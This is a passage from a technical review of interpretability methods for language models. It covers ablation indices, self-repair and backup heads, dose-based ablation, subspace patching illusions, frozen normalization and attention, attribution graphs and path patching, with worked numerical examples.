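For the full experiment they used 500 pairs of factual prompts and treated each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers as one component. Let $Y$ be the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. On each prompt they replaced the component's output at the last token with its output from a similar prompt, giving $Y_{\text{swap}}$, and separately with zero, giving $Y_{\text{zero}}$. Similar prompts are those with a close value of $Y$ and a similar amount of direct logit attribution in each layer. They then computed

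$$S_{\text{swap}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad S_{\text{zero}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \delta=S_{\text{swap}}-S_{\text{zero}} .$$

A positive $\delta$ means that wrong content does more harm than no output.

The first MLP layer had the highest $\delta$ of the 24 components, at 0.103, and the highest $S_{\text{swap}}$. It ranked much lower on standard scores, at ninth by zero ablation, eleventh by direct logit attribution and thirteenth by AtP*, the gradient method of Kramár and colleagues. The low rank by direct logit attribution makes sense because most of the layer's influence passes through later layers. When Guo and colleagues held the late layers at their original outputs during the swap, 82% of the effect disappeared.

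$S_{\text{swap}}$ was 0.081 when the two prompts asked about the same relation, such as who owns something, and 0.172 when they shared only the subject. So the layer mainly carries information about the type of question. This may be less sophisticated than it sounds, because only one attention layer comes before it, so its output at the last token probably depends heavily on the final word. The swap in the Yahoo example may have amounted largely to changing "by" to "in".

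A simplified version of their theory explains what $\delta$ measures. Suppose the component writes a fixed vector plus a part that varies between prompts and averages zero, and suppose $Y$ responds linearly. Let $N$ be the squared effect of the fixed part on $Y$ and $C$ the average squared effect of the varying part. Zeroing removes both, so the mean squared change is $C+N$. Swapping leaves the fixed part alone but removes one prompt's content and inserts another's, so the change is $2C$. Then

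$$\delta=\frac{2C-(C+N)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=\frac{C-N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

Swapping counts content twice because it deletes the correct information and adds false information. A component that writes only content would therefore have $S_{\text{swap}}$ exactly twice as large as $S_{\text{zero}}$, even if the model were no more sensitive to wrong content than to missing content. Under this linear approximation, the ratio $S_{\text{swap}}/S_{\text{zero}}$ cannot exceed 2. The measured ratio was 2.31 for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small and 5.37 for that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so something else must contribute, such as a nonlinear response in the later layers.

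Guo and colleagues' check with mean ablation supports the same conclusion. In the linear picture, replacing a component's output with its mean should do no more damage than replacing it with zero, because the mean keeps the fixed part. They also describe mean ablation as the gentler method. But their figures for the first MLP layer imply an index of 0.103 with the mean and about 0.078 with zero. $\delta$ is positive with either baseline, which supports their classification but not the simple model behind it.

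In the same check, the first MLP layer also ranked first under mean ablation. The appendix that reports this says the layer ranks first under zero ablation too, but the main text ranks it ninth. The ninth place probably comes from averaging the drop in the logit difference, which lets rises and falls cancel, and the first place from squaring the changes. If so, part of the advantage over standard scores comes from the squaring, and plain ablation scored the same way would also have found this layer.

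Guo and colleagues detect off-distribution inputs by flagging any component for which either index exceeds 1. An ideal version of the index, in which components vary independently, always lies between 0 and 1, so a larger value suggests that the intervention has pushed the model outside its normal range. They flagged 3 of 72 combinations of component and task, all in the first layer and none in factual recall. In one flagged case, where the task was to continue repeated text, replacing the first MLP layer's output moved the correct word, "refining", from first place to 3,408th. The replacement was an actual output from a real prompt, so even a realistic value can severely disrupt the computation around it.

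An index below 1 does not prove that the inputs were normal, and Guo and colleagues treat the flag as a screen for gross violations only. In factual recall, the flag did not trigger even when they chose the other prompt at random. It can also trigger wrongly for zeroing, because a large fixed part raises $S_{\text{zero}}$ without limit. In the two-dimensional example, $S_{\text{zero}}$ over the three equally likely prompts is about 1.36, even though the component writes zero on one of them.

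The labels "content" and "substrate" apply to a component only for a particular task. In the indirect object task, $\delta$ for the first MLP layer is −0.122, and the highest values shift to attention layers 9 and 10, counting from zero. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, swapping has its largest effect at the first attention layer, and zeroing that layer does even more damage. All of these results concern single-token answers and interventions at the last position.

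Guo and colleagues also tested their ranking by keeping only the top components and setting the others to zero at the last token. When they kept the top two of the 24 components, the model chose the right answer over the wrong one 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when they kept the top two as ranked by zero ablation. With eight kept, the two rankings were practically equal, at 81.6% and 81.4%.

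## How do the remaining components respond to a removal?

Whatever value takes a component's place, everything after it runs on an altered residual stream, and some later components change what they write. These changes can offset the removal or add to it. If $c$ is the removed output and $\tilde c$ its replacement, the amount that the rest of the model restores is

$$\text{repair}=\mathrm{DC}(c)-\mathrm{DC}(\tilde c)-\mathrm{TE}(c\to\tilde c).$$

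Rushing and Nanda use this definition, in which the first two terms give the logit drop expected from the component's own contribution and the last gives the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, its replacement adds nothing, and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. If neither an inert component nor its replacement adds anything to the logits, the first two terms are zero, so the total effect comes entirely from changes in other components.

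Two made-up cases show how such a response can mislead. In the first, component P adds 3 to the answer's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 2.1. Removing P also stops N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.9 and P looks minor. In the second, component Q writes only in directions that the unembedding ignores, so it adds nothing directly to any logit. But a later component R lowers the answer's logit by 2 whenever Q's signal is missing, so removing Q lowers that logit as much as removing a component that adds 2.

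A total effect of zero is also ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways it can arise. Under erasure, a later component always subtracts exactly what the first one adds, so the contribution never reaches the output. Under self-repair, the later component writes nothing until the first one is removed, and then supplies the missing amount. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but its contribution reaches the intact model's output only under self-repair.

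### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported an early example, the backup name movers in the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a fuller account of which components take over. Setting all three name movers to zero changed the direct contributions of GPT-2 small's heads to the logit difference between the two names as follows.

| | Intact | Name movers at zero | Change |
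|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| The model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The other 133 heads account for as much of the recovery as the documented backups do. Their combined effect pushed the intact model away from the correct name, but pushed it slightly toward that name after the knockout. Part of this change probably comes from the negative name movers, whose effect Wang and colleagues also saw weaken after the same knockout.

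Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because training with randomly missing activations encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior in their Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary, though it may contribute in other models.

"The Hydra Effect" resampled one whole layer's output at a time, at the last token of 1,209 prompts, and compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Most other attention layers hardly changed, but the late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less after the ablation.

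At middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct contribution best predicted the later response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. It is unclear why training produces this compensation, since ablations don't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component, which would favor having backups.

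### Rescaling and erasure

Removing components smaller than whole layers did not give clearer results. Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the remaining components restored part of the removed head's contribution on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens they restored more than the head had originally contributed, so the model did better without it.

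One of the two mechanisms identified is the change in normalization scale described earlier. Replacing a head's output usually lowers the scale, because that output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the scale fell in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation, measured on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. This model's last attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalization can respond to the removal of such a head. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit when the head's own contribution was positive.

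The second mechanism resembles component N in the made-up case. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that did most to restore the logit usually had a negative direct contribution that became less negative. They call this anti-erasure. The repair can be concentrated in a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons differ between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda do not report what share of self-repair comes from anti-erasure overall, partly because small changes in many other neurons largely cancel. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

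### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components constantly counteract an earlier signal, and that an ablation only removes that signal. A single ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on after a removal. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

Ahmad and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge statements true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differs in one detail. They measured the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, replacing the activations of just one or two MLP neurons with those from the partner prompt removed 53–57% of this gap. They call these neurons the core.

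A neuron's activation is a single number, so any replacement lies on one line. Let $a$ be the core neuron's activation on the current prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta=a'-a$, writing the value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The model is intact at $\lambda=1$, and $\lambda=-1$ is a full swap with the partner. At $\lambda=0$ the neuron has the same activation on both prompts, so its activation carries no information about which statement is true.

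Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement, 2 on the paired false statement, and 5 on average over the dataset.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Dataset mean | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

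Zero ablation here reverses the signal on one prompt and doubles it on the other, even though it looks like the simplest way to remove the neuron. Mean ablation halves the signal on the true statement and reverses it at half strength on the false one. The dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. If another pair has activations of 4.2 and 3.8, writing in the same mean of 5 gives a dose of +5 on the first prompt. In the real data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on the draw. Resampling from general text behaves like zero ablation plus noise if the neuron's average activation there is near zero.

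Ahmad and colleagues correctly describe the formula as a change of variable, but it has limits. A dose of zero removes the contrast between the two prompts, but the neuron may still write a large constant. A whole attention head outputs a vector, and the zero vector and the mean output usually lie off the line between its outputs on two prompts, so a dose describes only part of the replacement.

To measure how a later component $r$ responds, they held the core at a dose and replaced $r$'s activation with its activation on the partner prompt, where they held the core at the mirror-image value. The resulting drop in the logit gap is $r$'s contribution $E_r$, which is positive if $r$ supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the affine law

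$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

The first term is what $r$ contributes through routes that bypass the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is $r$'s sensitivity to the core. A counterweight is a component with a negative slope, and a relay is one with a positive slope.

For one neuron in Qwen, the own term is about −1.8 and the slope is −1.16. On the fitted line, its contribution is about −2.9 in the intact model, −1.8 with the core at its midpoint, and −0.6 after a full swap. The neuron only opposes the right answer less after the full swap than at the midpoint, but an observer comparing those two states would think it was helping the right answer. The core accounts for about 40% of this neuron's opposition in the intact model, and other inputs account for the rest. The core's median share was 39% across the 47 directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could estimate it.

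They chose candidates from the weights alone, taking neurons and other directions in the MLPs and attention heads that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 that come after the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) followed the law in the sense that their slope differed reliably from zero, which is a weaker condition than lying close to a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the response at ½ and −½ to within a median of 9% of each direction's range. Quadratic curves fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error. The test therefore supports a smooth, roughly linear response in this range. Beyond a full swap, the response flattens.

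Some of this regularity follows from the measurement. The core's activations on the two prompts differ by $\lambda\Delta$, so any component that responds roughly linearly to the core will show a difference proportional to $\lambda$. Many counterweights change sign at strong doses for the same reason. A component that always pushes against the core will push toward the right verdict once the core pushes toward the wrong one.

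Ahmad and colleagues also tested the published indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. McDougall and colleagues had already found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Their finding fits the large recovery among heads outside the documented backups.

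The two papers disagree about head 6 in layer 10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. In the dose experiment, its slope of −0.012 was within two standard errors of zero. The papers used different interventions, one zeroing three heads and the other swapping two. All ten later heads also passed Ahmad and colleagues' test under a second choice of reference prompts. Whether a weak head counts as responding evidently depends on the set-up.

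*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides independent evidence that the response is gradual. It scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the length of the backups' outputs relative to the intact model. The average rose from 1 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150, while random heads barely changed. Such even increases would be unlikely if the backups switched on at one common threshold. But both experiments average over many prompts, and an average can rise smoothly even if the component switches abruptly at a different point on each prompt.

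Opposition in the intact model is common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that across 18 models the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favor. But a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer before the ablation. For example, a head has a negative slope if it adds 0.05 to the answer's logit in the intact model and 0.10 when the name movers weaken. Such a head is already sensitive to the name movers before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out components that have no sensitivity in the intact model but become active under ablation.

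### How much of the repair is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling by LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues report that renormalization explains at most 4.5% of the response they audited. The two figures measure different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in a later neuron's contribution could come from the final normalization scale alone. If $g$ is the old scale divided by the new one, rescaling turns a contribution $E$ into $gE$, a change of $(g-1)E$. For the Qwen neuron at the most extreme dose they tried, −7, $g$ was 0.89 and the original contribution on true statements was −2.86. Rescaling therefore accounts for a change of about 0.31, or 4.5% of the actual change of 6.94. This was the highest percentage for three neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen.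 At a full swap, the highest was 0.6%. In half of the cases they list, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the actual change.

The same change of scale can look large by Rushing and Nanda's measure and negligible by Ahmad and colleagues'. Suppose a head adds 1 to an answer's logit of 15, and removing it lowers the scale enough to amplify everything else by 2%. The remaining 14 becomes 14.28, which restores 28% of the head's contribution. Now suppose a single later neuron's contribution goes from −0.5 to −0.2 after the same removal. Rescaling alone would have changed it by only −0.01, in the opposite direction. Ahmad and colleagues' measure compares two runs with the core at the same dose, so the amplification of all the other contributions, which is most of what Rushing and Nanda measured, cancels out.

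The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from an unrelated text, which tends to shorten the stream. A swap within a matched pair writes a signal of comparable size and can lengthen the stream, especially at extreme doses. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not carry over to deletion. They also measured a gap between two verdicts, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured one token's logit. That logit is often larger than such a gap, so rescaling changes it by a larger amount.

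The 30% is a rough figure. It comes from the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because some values were extreme. They note that the figure could also mean that rescaling exceeded the head's own contribution on about 30% of those tokens. Later in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different fraction. In the example above, if the rest of the model restored 0.56 in total, rescaling would account for 28% of the head's contribution but 50% of the repair.

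The frozen-scale test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* fills part of the gap because it does use deletion, and it left most of the backups' growth intact. But it tracks eight heads known to respond, so it provides little evidence about how much of the lost logit is restored by rescaling. Together, the results suggest that rescaling can restore a substantial part of a lost logit but explains little of why particular heads and neurons change their behavior.

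### Finding components that look dormant

A backup with no effect in the intact model will escape a search that removes one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes to remove each candidate $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a known set $S$, such as the name movers. Writing $z$ for the logits, with a subscript for whatever is missing, the two effects are

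$$\delta_u=z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}},\qquad \delta_{u|S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}} .$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal E(\delta_{u|S})-\mathcal E(\delta_u),\qquad \mathcal E(v)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t-\bar v)^2\Big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by those probabilities. $\mathcal E$ is therefore the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. Shifting every logit equally does not affect $\mathcal E$, and changing the logit of a very unlikely token has little effect on it.

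A toy model shows why one needs the second removal. Let the answer's logit be $q+(1-q)b$, where $q$ is 1 with the name movers present and 0 without them, and $b$ is the backup's output, which is 1 unless someone removes it. With $q=1$, removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, as for an irrelevant component. With $q=0$, removing it lowers the logit by 1. If $q$ falls gradually, the backup's effect grows gradually too, because it equals $1-q$. A backup can therefore have no effect in the intact model and still show the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

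The main test ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers, to see whether the eight documented backups ranked highest. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing one head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
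| Removing one head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two removals | 0.941 |

Freezing the normalization scales raised the last figure to 0.983, mainly by suppressing growth in other heads. The result also depends on removing the right heads first. Removing random sets of three heads at a similar depth, with similar damage and a similar change in output, gave only about 0.40. Researchers therefore need a good idea of the main circuit before they can use this method to find the backups.

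Holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model tests whether their response matters. With the name movers removed, this lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Doing the same to the eight heads with the highest growth, only four of which are documented backups, lowered it by 0.90. Other heads evidently take part in the repair, which is consistent with the table of contributions. Removing the name movers and the documented backups together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

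The backups were less hidden than the small model implies. Without any removal, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers' outputs scored 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name scored 0.96. This is consistent with the proof that intact-model scores can miss a backup, because the proof covers measures taken on each component separately and these rankings use other information. Ranking by growth is still more specific. When the name movers were removed too, removing the top eight heads by growth reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups better than removing the heads selected by the output-size ranking.

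The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. A head's growth correlated positively with the repair it carried in eleven of twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a partial circuit for repeated text helped more than adding random heads. The selected heads also helped more than each model's next-ranked induction heads, a stronger comparison, in five of the eight.

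### Patching a direction

An intervention can also activate a dormant pathway directly, without removing anything else. This can happen when researchers try to replace one piece of information inside a component and leave the rest alone. They pick a direction, a vector $v$ of length 1, and change the activation only along it. If the component's activations on prompts A and B are $a_A$ and $a_B$, patching from A into B gives

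$$a_B^{\text{patched}}=a_B+(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B)\,v .$$

If the model then gives A's answer on prompt B, it is tempting to conclude that the component carries the relevant information along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this does not follow. A direction can combine two unrelated parts:

$$v_{\text{illusory}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}}+v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

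The disconnected part differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output, while the dormant part can affect the output but does not normally vary.

As a hypothetical example, a component has two internal numbers. The first is 2 on prompt A and −2 on prompt B, and no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would add three times its value to the logit difference. Other components currently set that difference to +3 on A and −3 on B.

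| Patched from A into B | Activation on B | Logit difference on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −3 |
| First number | (2, 0) | −3 |
| Second number | (−2, 0) | −3 |
| Both numbers | (2, 0) | −3 |
| The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 2) | +3 |

Replacing the whole activation has no effect, but replacing part of it reverses the answer. The activations for the two prompts differ in the first number, and the patch transfers that difference to the second. Neither prompt produces the resulting activation, (0, 2).

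This can happen in many directions in an MLP layer. GPT-2 small's MLPs map 3,072 neurons to an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect object circuit, and found one that appeared to encode the order of the names. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported this second direction. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

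The same idea may explain a puzzle in fact editing. Hase and colleagues found that rank-one edits, which add the product of two vectors to a weight matrix, can change a fact even when made in layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, in which case its success would not be evidence that the layer stored the fact.

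"Illusion" may not be the right word, because the component in the example can also be described by its coordinates along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. On prompt A, the first adds 3 to the logit difference and the second subtracts 3. The component then contains two real signals that cancel, like a core and its counterweight, and the patch changes only one of them. Both descriptions give the same arithmetic, so patching alone cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs could exist but find them implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain one.

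Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the argument in a published reply. They showed that explanations Makelov and colleagues would accept can meet the definition of an illusion, and attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

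## What is measured when normalization and attention are held fixed?

An ordinary ablation lets everything after the removed component respond, so the result mixes the component's own influence with those responses. Holding normalization and attention fixed blocks some of them. The experimenter first runs the model normally on a prompt and stores every normalization scale and attention weight. In a second run on the same prompt, they replace the component's output and recompute the later layers, but each normalization step divides by its stored scale and each attention head uses its stored weights.

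Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$, $s_j$ its stored scale and $A_{ij}$ a stored attention weight. Leaving out the simple parts of the normalization, a frozen head writes

$$h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,\frac{W_Vx_j}{s_j}.$$

In the real model, $x_j$ also influences $s_j$ and $A_{ij}$. Here both are held constant, so the head's output is linear in the stream. Removing $c$ from the stream at position $j$ changes that output by $-A_{ij}W_OW_Vc/s_j$, whatever else the stream contains. Removing two components changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. The MLPs are still nonlinear unless the experimenter also fixes or replaces them.

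| How a removed component can affect the output | Nothing frozen | Scales frozen | Scales and attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unembedding reads its output | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Later heads copy its output through their values | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Later MLPs read its output | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Its output changes later queries or keys | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
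| Its output changes a normalization scale | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |

An idealized entropy neuron in the last layer affects the output only through the route in the bottom row. Freezing the normalization scale therefore makes its measured effect zero by construction, however much the neuron matters in the real model.

A run with normalization and attention frozen measures a modified model. This model matches the real one when nothing is removed, but after a removal it keeps the normalization scales and attention weights that the missing component helped to set. If removing a component has no effect in a frozen run, that does not show that the component is unnecessary in the real model. In GPT-2 small, for example, the first MLP layer helps to draw attention to the first token. Freezing the attention weights would preserve this attention sink after the MLP is removed and hide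 that part of the MLP's role.

A frozen run is more informative when compared with an unfrozen one. Stolfo and colleagues divided a neuron's effect with the scale frozen by its effect with the scale free, then subtracted the ratio from one. Effects of 0.02 and 0.10 give 0.8, while effects of 0.7 and 1.0 give only 0.3, although their absolute difference is larger. They chose the ratio because a neuron that strongly promotes a particular token can also produce a large absolute difference, and they were looking for neurons with little direct effect.

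Freezing also differs from how Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, because it keeps the original scale at each position, while they used one constant for all text.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use freezing to graph how a model reaches its answer on one prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with a large set of features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features, add back the transcoder's errors as constants, and freeze the attention weights and normalization scales. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

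Its only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds that switch features on. Before the threshold, the input to feature $t$ is a sum over everything earlier in the graph,

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. Each term is an edge. Without freezing, the edges would not add up like this, because $s$ could also change how much attention a head pays to some other token.

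A replacement model can match the original's output without working the same way inside. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over the following layers. The changes differed more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization is the cause, which is plausible because a large perturbation in the real model enlarges the normalization scale, which then shrinks everything in the stream.

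The larger omission is attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits the step that selects 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

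A word can also look inert in such a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows almost no influence of "National" on the answer. They suggest that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Their perturbation experiments on these examples would not reveal this effect, because those experiments also kept the attention weights at their original values.

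### Putting attention scores back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of the attention scores. If the streams at the attending token and at the token it might attend to are sums of features, $x_q=\sum_a f_a$ and $x_k=\sum_b g_b$, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{a,b}f_a^\top W_{QK}\,g_b .$$

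A hundred features on each side give 10,000 pairs, which the method ranks by size. It also computes how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so one can look up the pairs for the heads that contribute most.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads match features of the second "Aunt" with features on "Sally" that mark it as a name, and specifically as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to features that mark an option as the correct answer.

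For this intervention, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that other heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the altered ones stop. Freezing can therefore make a component look more important, because it blocks compensation by other heads, or less important, because it unintentionally hides routes through which the component affects the output.

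The pairs explain a token's score but not its share of the attention, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Their method also loses some of the earlier linearity. To keep track of individual heads, they use residual stream features instead of transcoder features, so edges that pass through MLPs are only local approximations.

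Two other methods search for the directions that determine attention, without building a full graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies low-dimensional signals that have a provable causal relationship to a head's attention pattern.

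### Removing a component from one route

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the indirect object circuit, also relies on freezing. To test whether an S-inhibition head acts through a name mover's query, the experimenter

1. runs the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, and stores the heads' outputs;
2. runs the original prompt again with the S-inhibition head's counterfactual output and all other heads frozen, and records the query that the name mover would compute;
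3. runs the original prompt a last time, gives the name mover that query, and lets everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference is the effect of that one route. Path patching freezes more than an attribution graph does. In an attribution graph, a head with frozen attention weights still passes on changes in its values, but path patching fixes the head's whole output, so no change can pass through it.

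Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use a coarser intervention. They record a component's output in a normal run, subtract it from the input of every later attention layer or every later MLP, and measure how much the model's perplexity rises. The unembedding still receives the component's output, so the effect has to come through later layers, which makes the test well suited to components with no direct contribution. They subtract the output before normalization, so the receiving layer's scale also changes.

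They tested whether a score from the normal run alone could predict this damage. For attention, the score measures how unevenly the component raises a head's attention scores across the tokens the head could attend to, since raising them all equally leaves its attention unchanged. For MLPs, it is the length of the vector the component adds to the neurons' inputs. Both scores treat the normalization scale as a constant. The figures below are rank correlations between score and damage among components of the same layer, averaged over layers.

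| Model | Cut from attention layers | Cut from MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high for scores computed without any intervention. But Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer. They chose the five to cover the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than five similar ones. The scores are also summed over all later layers and many sentences, so they measure a component's general importance, not its role in a particular answer.

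Chen and colleagues also trace credit for single answers back through the model. They hold the attention weights fixed but, unlike Ameisen and colleagues, pass some of the credit to the components that shaped the queries and keys. On the indirect object task, this recovers the connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries that path patching had established. The highest-ranked S-inhibition head has a median rank of 1 among the heads that feed a name mover's query, compared with 10 among those that feed its key. Because the method always divides credit equally between query, key and value, it can show which components feed each one but not which of the three matters most.

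Components in the first layer make large measured contributions on every prompt, even when no name repeats and there is no longer a task to perform. On those prompts, most of the credited heads that path patching had identified are no longer among the main contributors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first layer acts like a bias term, and that a large contribution does not prove a component necessary. Nor does a small contribution prove a component unnecessary. Chen and colleagues leave the first token out of one of their tests as a "causally inert attention sink". That may be fair for a test that zeroes token embeddings, because zeroing them barely affects the sink in GPT-2 small. But masking the same token's key would change the output of many heads.

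### When gradients misjudge an effect

Interventions like these need at least one run of the model for every component or route, which is why researchers often rely on attribution patching and its gradients instead. If $M$ is the output measure, $a$ the component's activation and $\delta$ the change that the patch makes,

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\text{smaller terms},$$

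where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right.

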